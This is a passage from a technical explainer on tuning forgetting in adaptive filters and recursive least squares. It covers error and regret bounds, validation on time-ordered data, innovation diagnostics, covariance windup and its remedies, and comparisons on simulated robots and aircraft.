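*A Novel Family of Adaptive Filtering Algorithms Based on The Logarithmic Cost* (2013) gives a formula with the same structure for a filter with several parameters and a fixed step size. The lag term is proportional to the total state noise divided by the step size, and the noise term is proportional to the step size times the total power of the features. Each added feature adds noise to the estimate, even if its true weight never changes, which is a reason to use a longer memory in larger models.

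*Incremental Roseland* (2026), a method for finding low-dimensional structure in data that arrive in batches, also divides error into sampling error and lag error. It converts memory length to sample size as well. An exponentially weighted average with memory length h has the same sampling error as a plain average of 2h − 1 observations, because the weights are unequal. The running example's memory of 10.5 therefore gives the precision of 20 equally weighted readings.

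The formula depends on the steps of the true value being independent. If the true value moves steadily in one direction, the lags add up instead of partly canceling. Suppose it rises by 0.1 at each reading, which is the typical step in the running example. With K = 0.095, the estimate settles about 0.95 below the true value, and the mean squared error is about 0.95, ten times its value on the random walk. The best fixed gain for this trend is about 0.28, which gives a mean squared error of 0.23.

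Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, covers both kinds of movement with one bound. Let W be the sum of the squared movements of the truth over T readings. When the learner observes the truth directly with independent noise, the total squared error is at most

(starting error)²/K + KrT/(2 − K) + W/K².

With a correct starting value, the gain that minimizes a slightly simplified version of this bound is (2W/(rT))^(1/3). For W/T = 0.01 and r = 1 this gives 0.27, close to the best gain for the steady trend, since the bound has to hold for the worst path. Khodadadian also proves that over a wide range of W no estimator can improve on this worst-case error by more than a constant factor, even if it uses future readings. But the proven upper and lower limits differ by a factor of about 8,000, so the result shows how the error grows with T and W but gives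 only a very rough idea of its size.

A value of q estimated from the size of past movements is a starting point. If past movements tended to continue in the same direction, the gain should be higher than the random-walk formula gives. If the trend is stable, adding a slope to the model as a second parameter is better, because the filter can then predict the movement.

### A bound that needs no noise model

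The error formula assumes random noise and a random walk. Researchers in online learning instead compare the learner with a moving comparator, which is any sequence of parameter settings, one per observation, chosen with full knowledge of the data. The excess loss, called dynamic regret, is the learner's total one-step-ahead loss minus the comparator's. The path length, L, is the total distance the comparator travels. Publications usually write it as P, but P already stands for the covariance here.

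For least squares with a forgetting factor, *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* proves that

**excess loss ≤ C₁dT/h + C₂hL + smaller terms,**

where d is the number of parameters, T the length of the stream and h the memory length. C₁ and C₂ depend only on how large the features, outcomes and parameters can be. The bound holds for every comparator at once and for any order of the data, including one that an opponent has picked.

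The term dT/h comes from the learner's finite memory. The random error in the newest observation enters the estimate in proportion to that observation's share of the evidence the learner uses. Without forgetting, this share falls like 1/t for each parameter, so the total over the stream grows only with the logarithm of T. With forgetting, the share stays near 1/h per parameter, which adds up to d/h at each step and dT/h over the stream.

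The term hL accounts for the error that movement adds. When the best parameters move, the learner's estimate still gives their old position the weight of about h observations. Until new data outweigh this evidence, each prediction is off by an amount that depends on the distance moved, so the added error is at most proportional to h times this distance. In the running example, a jump of 1 adds 5.5 to the total squared error at a memory length of 10.5, which fits this pattern.

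A longer memory lowers the cost of finite memory and raises the cost of movement. Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives C₁dT/h² = C₂L, and therefore

**h\* = √(C₁dT / (C₂L)), which is of order √(dT/L).**

For a model with d = 8 parameters, a stream of T = 1,000 observations and a path length of L = 5, ignoring the constants gives h\* = √(8,000/5) = 40, which corresponds to λ = 0.975. Both terms of the bound are then 200, for a total of 400. With a memory of 20 or 80 the total is 500, and with 10 or 160 it is 850. Getting the memory length wrong by a factor of two raises the bound by 25 percent, and getting it wrong by a factor of four more than doubles it.

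The memory length of 40 ignores the constants in the proof, so it may be a poor setting. If the features, outcomes and parameters all have size at most 1, those constants make the two leading terms of the bound about 2,400 at h = 40 and move the best memory length to about 57. The squared loss can't exceed 4 per observation in this case, or 4,000 in total, so the bound is not much better than that limit. The bound is useful for adjusting a memory length that already works. If the number of parameters quadruples and the drift stays the same, the memory should roughly double, and if the drift becomes four times as fast, it should roughly halve.

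Path length also includes movement back and forth. In the running example's random walk, the true value moves about 0.08 per reading, so the formula gives a memory of √(1/0.08), or 3.5, again ignoring constants, while the best value is 10.5. For data that fluctuate around a slowly moving level, the worst-case formula leads to too much forgetting.

The proof also assumes that the learner's estimates stay within a fixed range. Forgetting alone doesn't ensure this, because windup can make the estimates unstable.

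### How good discounting can be

*Online Linear Regression in Dynamic Environments via Discounting* (Jacobsen and Cutkosky, 2024) removes the assumption about the range of the estimates. It starts from the Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster, a variant of ridge regression that adds the current feature vector to its evidence before it predicts. The forecaster's excess loss grows only with the logarithm of T against a fixed comparator, but it can grow in proportion to T against a moving one, because the forecaster can fail after a jump as the filter without inflation does.

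They then multiply the old evidence by a forgetting factor at each step. They also let the learner use a hint, which is any guess at the outcome that is available before the prediction, such as the previous outcome. In terms of the memory length, the part of their bound that depends on forgetting is

(h − 1) × variation + d/(2(h − 1)) × sum of squared hint errors.

The variation measures how much worse each new comparator setting fits recent observations than the setting before it. A short memory adds little loss when the hints are accurate, because the noise then has less effect on the predictions. With the best h, the total excess loss is of order d log T + √(dT × variation).

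They also prove a matching lower bound. In their construction, the features cycle through the d coordinates, and each outcome is randomly positive or negative, so no learner can predict it. A comparator that changes once every d rounds fits every outcome exactly, because each of its parameters only has to fit one outcome between changes. Every learner must therefore lose to this comparator by at least the stated order on some sequence. In this general setting, no other method can improve on discounting by more than a constant factor. The best forgetting factor need not be known in advance if several are run side by side.

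Two papers extend this result. *Dynamic Regret via Discounted-to-Dynamic Reduction* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter proof, which first bounds the learner's loss against a fixed comparator with exponentially weighted observations, then converts this into a bound against a moving comparator. The argument also covers logistic regression and avoids the exponentially large factors that bounds for that model usually contain. *Dynamic Regret for Online Regression in RKHS via Discounted VAW* (Rokhlin and Karapetyants, 2026) extends discounting to kernel models, which represent nonlinear functions through similarities between inputs.

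Rokhlin and Karapetyants also give an explicit formula for the best forgetting factor in terms of path length. In the example with d = 8, T = 1,000 and L = 5, with all sizes at most 1, outcomes of ±1 and a hint of zero, the formula gives a memory of 21, while the constants of *Hedging Memory Horizons* gave 57. Both are of order √(dT/L), so the theory narrows the memory to a range, and the exact value has to be tuned.

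Learners that do more than discount at one fixed rate can have lower excess loss. *Non-stationary Online Learning for Curved Losses* (Zhang, Zhao and Sugiyama, 2025) proves a bound on excess loss of order dT^(1/3)L^(2/3) for squared and logistic loss, apart from logarithmic factors. At each step, the learner mixes a small share of its starting distribution back into its current one. Unlike Kárný's geometric mean, this ordinary weighted average turns the distribution into a mixture of many bell curves, which takes more computation.

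*From Switching to Dynamic Regret* (2026) reaches the same dependence on T and L more simply, using any single algorithm that can follow an occasionally switching comparator. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Dimension-Optimal Dynamic Regret in Exp-Concave Online Learning*, then reduce the dependence on the number of parameters to d^(1/3) and prove that no method can reduce it further. For the example stream, their rate is about 58, compared with 200 for √(dTL), ignoring constants and logarithms. This doesn't contradict Jacobsen and Cutkosky's lower bound, because they measure movement by changes in loss, while Li and colleagues measure it by distance within a bounded region.

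A fixed memory length can do poorly when the truth jumps. With 1,000 readings, r = 1, and a truth that jumps by 1 halfway through and is otherwise constant, the best fixed gain is about 0.032. Its squared prediction errors total about 32 more than the unavoidable noise, half from the jump and half from forgetting during the calm stretches. A learner that knew when the jump happened and started a new average there would have an excess of only about 15. Zhang and colleagues note that it was unclear how to tune a single step size to reach the faster rate, even with a known path length. When changes are rare and large, whether to keep the memory length fixed therefore matters more than which length to use.

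### Tuning on past data

In practice the choice comes from replaying past data and comparing the one-step-ahead loss of several settings. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a past stretch of the stream in its original order, long enough to contain changes of the kind expected later.
2. List candidate memory lengths that grow by a constant factor, such as 5, 10, 20, 40 and so on up to the length of the stretch.
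3. Run the filter once for each candidate. Record the loss of every prediction before the filter trains on that observation, and leave out the warm-up.
4. Keep the candidate with the lowest average loss. If it is the shortest or the longest on the list, extend the list in that direction.

The candidate memory lengths are spaced geometrically because the relative increase in error from a wrong length depends on its ratio to the best one. If the memory is ρ times too long or too short, the sum of the two leading terms of the bound grows by a factor of (ρ + 1/ρ)/2. For small gains, the error variance on a random walk grows by the same factor. When each candidate is twice the one before, the nearest is within a factor of 1.41 of the best length, so the increase is at most 6 percent. Eleven such candidates cover memory lengths from 5 to 5,000. *Hedging Memory Horizons* uses 15 values between 20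 and 5,000, each about 1.5 times the one before.

The test stretch has to be longer than people might expect. In the running example, the average squared innovation is 1.105 with the best gain and 1.134 with twice that gain. Most of this error is noise in the readings, which no gain can remove. By direct calculation, it takes roughly 600 readings to separate the two gains by two standard errors. Fewer than 100 would be enough to distinguish a gain of 0.5 from the best one. If two neighboring candidates are nearly equal on a short stretch, the data don't show which is better, and the choice should depend on how much harm a slow response to a change would do.

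Shuffled validation, the standard method for data without a time order, gives the wrong answer here. Shuffling the whole stream removes the drift, so the best forecast of the next reading is the average of all the others, and the longest memory would always score best. Holding out random observations is also misleading if the model can train on later ones. In the running example, past readings alone predict the true value with an error variance of 0.105. Adding future readings halves this to 0.053, so the test shows an accuracy that no forecaster can reach.

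*TabReD* (2024), a benchmark of industrial prediction tasks with time stamps, compares random and time-based test sets. The two kinds of test set gave different model rankings and different gaps between models. Decision-tree models did relatively better on the random test sets, possibly because they used leaked information about time.

In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) report a result that seems to point the other way. They chose among neural networks for tabular data using either a random validation set or the most recent part of the training period, then tested the chosen models on later data. The random split gave clearly better models, although its results were unstable. They attribute its advantage to two defects of the usual time split, which keeps the newest data out of training and leaves a gap between training and validation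 data that differs from the gap the model faces later. They then designed a time split that reduces both problems. It performed nearly as well as the random split, with more stable results.

Cai and Ye's models are trained once and then stay fixed, whereas an online learner trains on each observation right after predicting it. One-step-ahead testing therefore withholds no recent data, and the time between training and prediction is the same in the test as in use. Their evidence is a good reason not to hold out the last months of data when fitting a static model, but it doesn't support shuffling the stream when choosing a forgetting factor.

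### Calm periods, breaks and late labels

A setting can only reflect the changes that occur in the data used to tune it. Suppose the true value is constant throughout the tuning period. The average squared innovation is then about 1.005 with a gain of 0.01 and 1.05 with a gain of 0.095, so the test selects the lower gain, which gives the longer memory. If the true value later jumps by 1, the low-gain filter accumulates an extra squared error of 50 and the high-gain filter only 5.5. The difference, about 45, equals the low-gain filter's advantage over 1,000 readings without a jump. The high-gain filter is therefore better if jumps of this size occur more often than about once in 1,000 readings, but tuning data without jumps contain no information about how often they occur.

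Real data can differ this much between periods. On French electricity demand, *Hedging Memory Horizons* found in hindsight that the best forgetting factor was 0.9990 before the 2020 lockdown and 0.9773 during it, which correspond to memories of 1,000 and 44 days. If the past data include a break, the tuning period should include it. If they don't, an operator can add artificial jumps of a plausible size and frequency before tuning. This makes the assumption about future breaks explicit, whereas tuning on calm data implicitly assumes there will be none.

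Late outcomes are a separate source of lag. A bank may learn only after weeks that a payment was fraudulent. If outcomes arrive ten readings late, the learner predicts today's value from an estimate of the true value ten readings ago. On the random walk of the running example, this adds 10q, or 0.1, to the error variance of the prediction, raising it from 0.105 to 0.205. The best gain stays the same, because the added error doesn't depend on the gain. After a jump, the learner's error stays at its full size for ten more readings, whatever its memory length. For a jump of 1, this adds 10 to the total squared error, almost twice the 5.5 that the filter's own lag adds.

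If a drift starts at observation 5,000 and outcomes arrive 500 observations late, the learner sees no outcome from the new conditions until observation 5,500. *DT-GOL* (2026), a method for learning with delayed outcomes, calls this interval the "blind adaptation zone". Drift detectors that rely on prediction errors also miss the change during this interval.

For gradual drift, the delay before outcomes arrive has to be compared with the time the change takes. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) divides the delay by the drift period, and its experiments treat a ratio of 0.25 as safe. At a ratio of 1, the arriving outcomes mix old and new conditions, and at 2 they describe conditions that no longer exist. By this measure, any delay is unsafe when the change is instant. When the ratio is above 1, more forgetting mostly makes the estimate noisier, and getting outcomes sooner is more useful,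 for example by checking a small random sample of cases immediately.

Delay also affects the tuning. The replay has to release each past outcome at the time it arrived, or the learner will react to changes faster in the test than it can in use. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) cites a comparison by Parreira and Prati over eleven data sets and seven delays, in which measured performance fell as the delay grew. It also distinguishes two cases. If neither the delay nor the choice of which outcomes arrive depends on the model or on the outcome, the measured loss is correct but out of date. If a bank never learns what would have happened to the loans it refused, the measured loss is biased, and waiting doesn't correct it.

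### Checking the innovations

The filter's innovations show whether the chosen amount of forgetting fits the data. If the model is right, the innovations average zero, have the variance that the filter predicts, and are uncorrelated with one another. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) lists these among its conditions for a consistent filter. *Introduction to the Kalman Filter and Tuning its Statistics* (2015) explains that uncorrelated innovations mean the filter has extracted all the information in the data. A pattern in the innovations would allow a better forecast.

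**The variance ratio.** The ratio of each squared innovation to its predicted variance should average close to 1. The predicted variance is P + q + r for one parameter and xᵀ(P + Q)x + r in regression. *Weak in the NEES?* (2018) calls a filter overconfident if the average is significantly above 1 and underconfident if it is significantly below.

The lag-one autocorrelation of the innovations is the average product of each innovation and the next, divided by the average squared innovation. If the gain is too low, each update corrects too little of the error, so the rest appears again in the next innovation and the autocorrelation is positive. If the gain is too high, each update moves the estimate too far toward a noisy reading, so the next innovation tends to have the opposite sign and the autocorrelation is negative.

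In the scalar case, let A be the error variance just before an update. The covariance between two successive innovations is then (1 − K)A − Kr, which is zero exactly when K = A/(A + r), the Kalman gain. The table gives both checks for the running example, where the true values are r = 1 and q = 0.01. Each filter uses the true r but a value of q that produces the stated gain.

| Gain K | Predicted variance | Actual variance | Variance ratio | Autocorrelation |
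|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.51 | 1.49 | +0.33 |
| 0.048 | 1.05 | 1.13 | 1.08 | +0.07 |
| 0.095 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.19 | 1.23 | 1.13 | 0.92 | −0.07 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.35 | 0.67 | −0.24 |

With n innovations from a well-tuned filter, the measured autocorrelation is usually within 2/√n of zero, and the variance ratio is usually within 2√(2/n) of 1. For 1,000 innovations, these limits are 0.06 and 0.09. A gain that is wrong by a factor of two is therefore barely detectable after 1,000 readings, while the gain of 0.01 is detectable after about 40.

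A filter can pass one check and fail the other. Suppose the operator of the running example enters r = 4 and q = 0.04. The ratio q/r is right, so the gain is still 0.095, the estimates are the same as before and the autocorrelation is zero. But the variance ratio is 0.25, because the filter reports four times the correct variance. Conversely, a filter with a gain of 0.5 and r = 0.67 passes the variance check although it forgets far too fast. It is best to adjust the amount of forgetting first, until the autocorrelation is near zero, and then multiply both q and r by the average variance ratio, which corrects the reported uncertainty without changing the gain.

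Positive autocorrelation in the innovations can come from correlated observation errors as well as from too little forgetting. A sensor might, for instance, read too high for several minutes. If the true value never moves and each reading's error has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, a filter with a gain of 0.095 has innovations with an autocorrelation of 0.43. The variance of its estimate is 0.13, compared with 0.05 for independent errors. An operator who mistakes the autocorrelation for drift will raise the gain and make the estimate worse. Khodadadian's analysis shows that correlated noise increases the noise term but not the lag term, so the best gain is lower. For a correlation of 0.5, the noise term in his bound triples.

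The same problem appears in an epidemic model. *Extended Kalman Filter-Based State Estimation for a Nine-Compartment Nonlinear Epidemic Model* (2026) calibrated a filter on Italy's third wave of COVID-19. The innovations for hospital admissions and deaths were close to the expected limits, but those for vaccinations were strongly autocorrelated. The paper points to batch reporting and weekend cycles, and proposes modelling the reporting process. More forgetting would not have removed a weekly pattern.

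It helps to check the autocorrelation of innovations more than one step apart. *A Kalman Filter Approach for Biomolecular Systems with Noise Covariance Updating* (2017) computes it at lags of 1 to 100 steps and compares several fixed values of the state noise. On a random walk, a gain that is too low produces positive autocorrelations that shrink by a factor of 1 − K with each additional step of lag. A reporting cycle instead produces peaks at regular lags, such as 7 and 14 days. Movement that continues in the same direction also leaves a pattern in the innovations. *An Adaptive Kalman Filter that Learns the Coloring Dynamics* (2026) proves, for linear systems with constant dynamics and independent observation noise, that the innovations are uncorrelated only if the steps of the state are too. Its filter therefore models how the steps depend on one another and chooses the model's parameters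 by minimizing the autocorrelation of the innovations.

Many filters treat any reading whose innovation exceeds a limit as an outlier and ignore it. The remaining innovations are smaller on average, so the variance ratio also needs to be corrected for this. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) studies the effect in filters whose model and covariances are exactly right. For normally distributed innovations, a limit of three standard deviations lowers the expected variance ratio from 1 to 0.97, and a limit of two lowers it to 0.77. An operator who doesn't know this may reduce r until the ratio is back at 1. The filter then predicts smaller innovations than occur, rejects more good readings as outliers, and the remaining innovations again look too small.

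## Stopping the covariance from growing without limit

Innovations can be used to check only the parameters that the incoming observations depend on. A forgetting factor causes windup in parameters that receive no data, and the innovations don't reveal it. Most research on windup comes from control engineering, where a regression filter with a forgetting factor is usually called recursive least squares.

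### How windup happens

A forgetting factor discounts the evidence in every direction (that is, about every weighted combination of the parameters), but each observation adds evidence only along its own feature vector x. Suppose a model has two weights, with noise variance r = 1 and forgetting factor λ = 0.99. Each weight starts with a variance of 0.01, equivalent to 100 readings, and the second feature is always zero from then on.

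1. At each step, the first weight loses one percent of its evidence and gains one reading's worth, so it stays at 100.
2. The second weight loses one percent and gains nothing. After 1,000 steps it has 100 × 0.99^1000, or 0.004 of a reading.
3. The variance is the reciprocal of the evidence, so it has grown by a factor of about 23,000, from 0.01 to about 230.
4. When the second feature reappears with a value of 1, its weight gets a gain of 230/231, or 0.996.

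One noisy reading therefore replaces an estimate that was based on about 100 readings. The table compares this growth with the growth under additive inflation, starting from the same variance of 0.01.

| Steps without data | Dividing by 0.99 | Adding 0.01 | Adding 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.027 | 1.01 | 0.02 |
| 500 | 1.5 | 5.01 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 230 | 10.01 | 0.11 |
| 2,000 | 5.4 million | 20.01 | 0.21 |

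State noise makes the variance grow linearly, so it takes far longer to cause trouble than a forgetting factor does. State noise of 0.0001, which matches λ = 0.99 under steady data, raises the variance to 0.11 and the gain to 0.10 over 1,000 steps. State noise of 0.01, which corresponds to a memory of about ten readings, adds 10 to the variance over the same period, enough for a gain of 0.91.

Windup can happen even if no feature ever disappears. If two thermometers always agree, the data determine only the sum of their weights, and predictions stay good until the thermometers disagree. Goel, Bruce and Bernstein (2020), in *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting*, simulate two features that are always equal, with λ = 0.99. The variance of the sum of the weights stays bounded, but the variance of their difference diverges.

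### How windup shows

The most visible sign is a burst, a sudden jump in the estimates when a direction that has been missing from the data reappears. In the example, if the second weight has not changed, its estimate has an error variance of about 0.005 before the feature reappears. After one reading with a gain of 0.996, the error variance is 0.99, about 200 times as large. With that gain, whoever supplies the reading almost entirely determines the estimate. In *Adaptive Koopman Predictive Control without Persistent Excitation via Matrix Normal Invariant Priors*, Lazar (2026) produced a burst in a simulated control system by holding its target constant for 40 seconds (2,000 steps). The system changed during that time, and when the target began to move again, the filter with a forgetting factor overreacted.

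Predictive variances become very large on rare inputs. In the example, the predictive standard deviation for an input that uses the second feature is about 15, although the readings scatter by only 1. An alarm set at three standard deviations would not go off for an error of 40.

The growth eventually causes numerical errors too. Standard floating-point numbers hold about 16 significant digits. With λ = 0.99, the ratio between the largest and smallest variances passes 10¹⁶ after about 3,700 steps without data, and rounding errors can then overwhelm the small variances. Goel and colleagues fitted a ten-parameter model to a signal made of three sine waves, which carries information about only six combinations of the parameters. With λ = 0.999, the ratio grew so large that rounding errors made the estimates diverge, even though the data contained no noise.

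The one-step-ahead loss doesn't reveal the problem in time. For constant parameters and noise-free data, Goel and colleagues prove that the prediction errors shrink to zero whether or not the data determine all the parameters. In one of their examples, two choices of input led to different parameter estimates, both wrong, while the prediction errors still vanished. They suggest monitoring the condition number of P, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue (the eigenvalues are the variances along its principal axes). With a forgetting factor, a condition number that keeps growing means that some direction is not receiving data.

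### Persistent excitation

Persistent excitation rules out windup. It requires every long enough stretch of the stream to contain at least a minimum amount of information about every combination of the parameters. Formally, there must be a fixed number of steps m and a fixed α > 0 such that the sum of xxᵀ over any m consecutive steps is at least αI.

Goel and colleagues prove that, for a constant λ below 1, the covariance stays between two positive limits if and only if the data are persistently exciting. Under persistent excitation, if the true parameters are constant and the data noise-free, the estimation error shrinks geometrically, compared with a rate of 1/t without forgetting. If excitation is missing, some variances grow without limit when λ is below 1, whereas no variance ever exceeds its starting value when λ = 1.

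Persistent excitation keeps the covariance bounded, but the bound can be too high to be useful. For example, a daily demand forecast with λ = 0.99 might include a feature that equals 1 only at Christmas. Persistent excitation can hold over stretches of one year, but last year's Christmas has only 0.99^365, or 2.6 percent, of the weight of this year's. If the other weights are well known, the estimate of the Christmas effect uses the equivalent of 1.03 Christmases of data, however many years the learner has seen. Raising λ enough to remember several Christmases would make the rest of the model adapt too slowly, so a feature like this needs its own forgetting factor.

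In control applications the condition often fails because, as Lazar points out, a good controller keeps the system steady, and steady data contain little information.

### Forgetting only where data arrive

Stopping forgetting when the data become uninformative doesn't work if all directions share one forgetting rate. *On sparsity and directional forgetting in adaptive control* (Ogri, Satharasi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a rule that lowers the rate as the evidence in the weakest direction approaches a threshold. In one example, both features equal 1 from some point on. The evidence about the difference between the weights decays to the threshold, and forgetting stops for good. Evidence about the sum then accumulates without limit, so the learner no longer adapts even in the direction where it has data. Forcing forgetting whenever the strongest direction has too much evidence prevents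 this, but it can erase all the evidence about the weak directions.

Directional forgetting, which Kulhavý and Kárný proposed in 1984, discounts old evidence only in the directions that the new observation informs. A recent version is the method of Lai and Bernstein (2024), in *SIFt-RLS*, short for subspace of information forgetting. For a single outcome per step, it replaces division by λ with

**P + [(1 − λ)/λ] · xxᵀ / (xᵀP⁻¹x),**

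followed by the ordinary update. If xᵀx is below a threshold ε, the rule skips the observation altogether. With one parameter the formula reduces to P/λ. In the earlier example of two uncorrelated weights with variances 0.1 and 0.9 and λ = 0.905, an observation with x = (1, 0) raises only the first variance, to 0.1105, and leaves the second at 0.9.

Lai and Bernstein prove that, with r = 1 and any sequence of features, no variance ever exceeds the larger of (1 − λ)/ε and the starting maximum. If the features are bounded, the variances also have a positive lower limit, so the learner can always adapt where data arrive. For constant parameters and noise-free data, the estimation error stays bounded, but it is guaranteed to go to zero only under persistent excitation.

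Goel and colleagues propose variable-direction forgetting, which finds the principal axes of P and multiplies the evidence by λ only along the axes where the new feature vector's component exceeds a threshold. In their simulations this kept the covariance bounded on the three-sine-wave data, though the estimates didn't reach the true values. Their proof of an upper limit on the covariance assumes persistent excitation, so it doesn't cover the case they designed the rule for.

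Lai and Bernstein compared seven methods on a simulated stream of 1,200 steps with four drifting parameters. The data informed mainly the first two parameters for 400 steps, then the other two, then a single combination of two parameters. Without forgetting, the learner couldn't track the changes. Ordinary forgetting, variable-direction forgetting and two other methods tracked the parameters that had data, but windup caused large errors in the rest. SIFt kept the largest variance near 1 and barely changed the estimates of parameters that received no data. The only other method that did this used separate forgetting factors, which Lai and Bernstein set by hand, knowing in advance which parameters would receive data. The comparison used one simulated stream with settings chosen by SIFt's designers, so it is more useful for illustrating the mechanism than for ranking the methods.

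Directional forgetting leaves the variance of an unobserved parameter unchanged, as if the parameter were constant. If the parameter has changed, the learner corrects the old estimate slowly once data return. Shin and Lee (2020), in *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation*, report that in the 1984 rule, an older version, some variances can even shrink to zero, after which the learner no longer tracks changes in those directions.

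### Limiting the covariance directly

Other remedies keep the ordinary forgetting factor but limit its effect on P. Error-gated inflation updates the covariance only when the innovation is larger than a threshold. When the error is small, P stays frozen, although the estimate may still move. The rationale is that forgetting is unnecessary when the model predicts well. But noise also produces large innovations. If r = 1 and the threshold is 1, about 32 percent of innovations exceed it even when the model is right. In the two-weight example, the unseen variance then rises from 0.01 to only about 0.25 in 1,000 steps, but it reaches about 150 after 3,000. Gating at this threshold slows windup to about a third of its usual rate, but the variance still grows without limit as long as errors keep exceeding the threshold.

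A constant-trace rule multiplies P after each update by the factor that returns its trace, the sum of the variances, to a fixed total. No variance can then exceed the total, but individual variances have no lower limit, and the variance of an unseen direction gradually takes up most of the total. If the total in the two-weight example stays at 0.02, the unseen weight holds about 0.019 of it after 1,000 steps and the observed weight only 0.001. New readings of the observed weight then get a gain of 0.001 instead of 0.01, and the gain keeps falling, so the estimate of that weight almost stops responding to new data.

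An eigenvalue cap avoids this side effect. It finds the principal axes of P, lowers any variance along them that exceeds a limit to that limit, and leaves the others unchanged. The prior variance is a reasonable limit, because the estimate of a parameter should not be less certain than it was before any data arrived. Finding the axes takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters, which is practical for dozens of parameters but not for millions. The features also need a common scale, because one limit applies to variances that could otherwise have different units.

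Mixing the prior's variance back in, as the hybrid rule does, sets a similar limit on the variances without computing the axes. Shin and Lee add a constant δI to the inverse covariance at each step. With r = 1, no variance can then exceed (1 − λ)/δ, whatever the data, if all of them start below that limit. For λ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 1. *Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares* calls the same idea exponential resetting, because the covariance returns to a chosen value when no data arrive.

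Shin and Lee tested their rule on a simulated aircraft with an uncontrolled rolling motion. One of the six model parameters changed sharply after 50 seconds, and after 60 seconds the data contained little but noise. Ordinary forgetting adapted quickly to the change but then diverged. Two directional methods stayed bounded but didn't recover from the change before the data became mostly noise. The rule with δ adapted quickly and stayed stable.

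### When data return

The table compares the remedies in the two-weight example after 1,000 steps without data on the second weight, using figures computed from the recursions. All the remedies have a memory of 100 readings under steady data. The fourth column assumes that the second weight did not change during the 1,000 steps, and the fifth assumes that it moved by 1.

| Inflation rule | Variance | Gain on next reading | Error variance after one reading, weight unchanged | Error left after ten readings, weight moved by 1 |
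|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by λ = 0.99 | 230 | 0.996 | 0.99 | under 0.001 |
| Cap at 1, or restore a prior variance of 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Add q = 0.0001 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.47 |
| Forget only along x | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.90 |

The right choice depends on how the parameters change while they are not observed. Directional forgetting suits a parameter that changes only when it is in use, such as the wear of a machine that stands idle between jobs. Additive inflation suits parameters that drift whether or not data arrive, if q is set correctly. A cap or a restored prior is a good safeguard when the amount of drift is unknown. With either one, the filter produces one noisy estimate after each gap but recovers from a large change within about ten readings.

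### Two comparisons on robots

*Covariance-Regulated Recursive Koopman Learning for Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Time-Varying Dynamics* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these remedies on the same data. Koopman learning fits a linear model to nonlinear dynamics by predicting a list of functions of the state as well as the state itself. The paper uses either polynomials or bump-shaped functions for this list. Each bump function is close to zero except in one small region, so a robot that stays in one region leaves most of them without data.

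The main test simulated a two-wheeled robot for 5,000 steps with λ = 0.98. Wheel slip and friction appeared and disappeared without any signal to the learner. Gu and colleagues measured the one-step prediction error, and then the tracking error when a controller used the model to follow a path.

| Inflation rule | One-step error, bumps | Size of P at the end, bumps | Tracking error, bumps | Tracking error, polynomials |
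|---|---|---|---|---|
| No online learning | 0.0130 | – | 0.045 | – |
| Divide by λ | 1.95 | 2.5 × 10⁴⁶ | 73 | 0.20 |
| Freeze P when the error is small | 0.0011 | 3,500 | 0.039 | 36 |
| Freeze P and the estimate | 0.0046 | 24,000 | 0.039 | 9.7 |
| Constant trace | 0.0056 | 660 | 0.043 | 70 |
| SIFt | 0.0042 | 350 | 0.039 | 0.14 |

Plain division by λ failed completely with the bump functions. The size of the failure is consistent with the growth in variance, since each variance started at 100 and dividing by 0.98 at each of 5,000 steps multiplies it by 7 × 10⁴³. All four remedies prevented this and tracked the path slightly better than the model without online learning.

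Error gating had a lower one-step error than SIFt at a threshold of 0.01, but at 0.03 its error was 0.0056, higher than SIFt's. The same threshold that skipped 98 percent of covariance updates with the bump functions skipped only 3 percent with polynomials. SIFt was also more accurate over 50 steps, with an error of 0.17 compared with 0.32. Its proven ceiling on the covariance mattered little here, because ε = 10⁻¹⁰ allows variances up to 200 million, and the covariance stayed small without it.

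Error gating and the constant-trace rule led to tracking failures with polynomials, although their one-step errors were low. Gu and colleagues explain that errors in the coefficients can cancel on the recorded path but not on the other paths a controller considers. With error gating, the controller kept the robot's forward speed at zero, its lower limit, in 77 percent of the steps. A low one-step loss is enough for a learner that only forecasts, but not for one whose model has to predict what would happen under a different action.

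The remedies made little difference on flight data from a 26-gram flapping-wing vehicle. Every online method beat the fixed model by at least 22 percent when training used pitch maneuvers and the model was then applied to yaw maneuvers, or the reverse. In most of these tests, plain division by λ did as well as the remedies or slightly better, because no catastrophic windup occurred.

Lazar ran a modified version of the robot test and added shrinkage toward a model fitted in advance. With shrinkage factor γ and prior covariance V, the covariance before each observation provably stays between (1 − γ²)V and V for any data. Over 15 simulated runs, the median position error was 1.4 to 1.5 centimeters with shrinkage, 3.3 with error gating, 3.6 with plain division, 3.9 with SIFt and 5.9 with the fixed model.

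This test favored shrinkage because the robot returned to its original condition, which the prior described exactly. After the return, the error was 0.7 centimeters with shrinkage and 3.4 centimeters with SIFt. In a power-system simulation, shrinkage had a higher error than plain division before the fault because it pulled the estimate toward an imperfect offline model. The hybrid rule avoids this bias.

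## Letting the data set the rate of forgetting

The remedies for windup limit how uncertain a filter can become, but the operator still sets the rate of forgetting in advance. The best memory length for French electricity demand was far shorter during the 2020 lockdown than before it, so no single value was close to the best in both periods. A learner can instead adjust its own rate by estimating the state noise from its errors, inferring when the data changed and dropping what came before, or running several memory lengths at once and relying on those that predict best.

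### Matching the innovations to their predicted variance

An adaptive filter can run the variance check on its innovations continuously. It raises q when the squared innovations average more than it predicts and lowers q when they average less. With one parameter, a known r and a constant gain K, the error formula for a random walk links q to the average squared innovation D:

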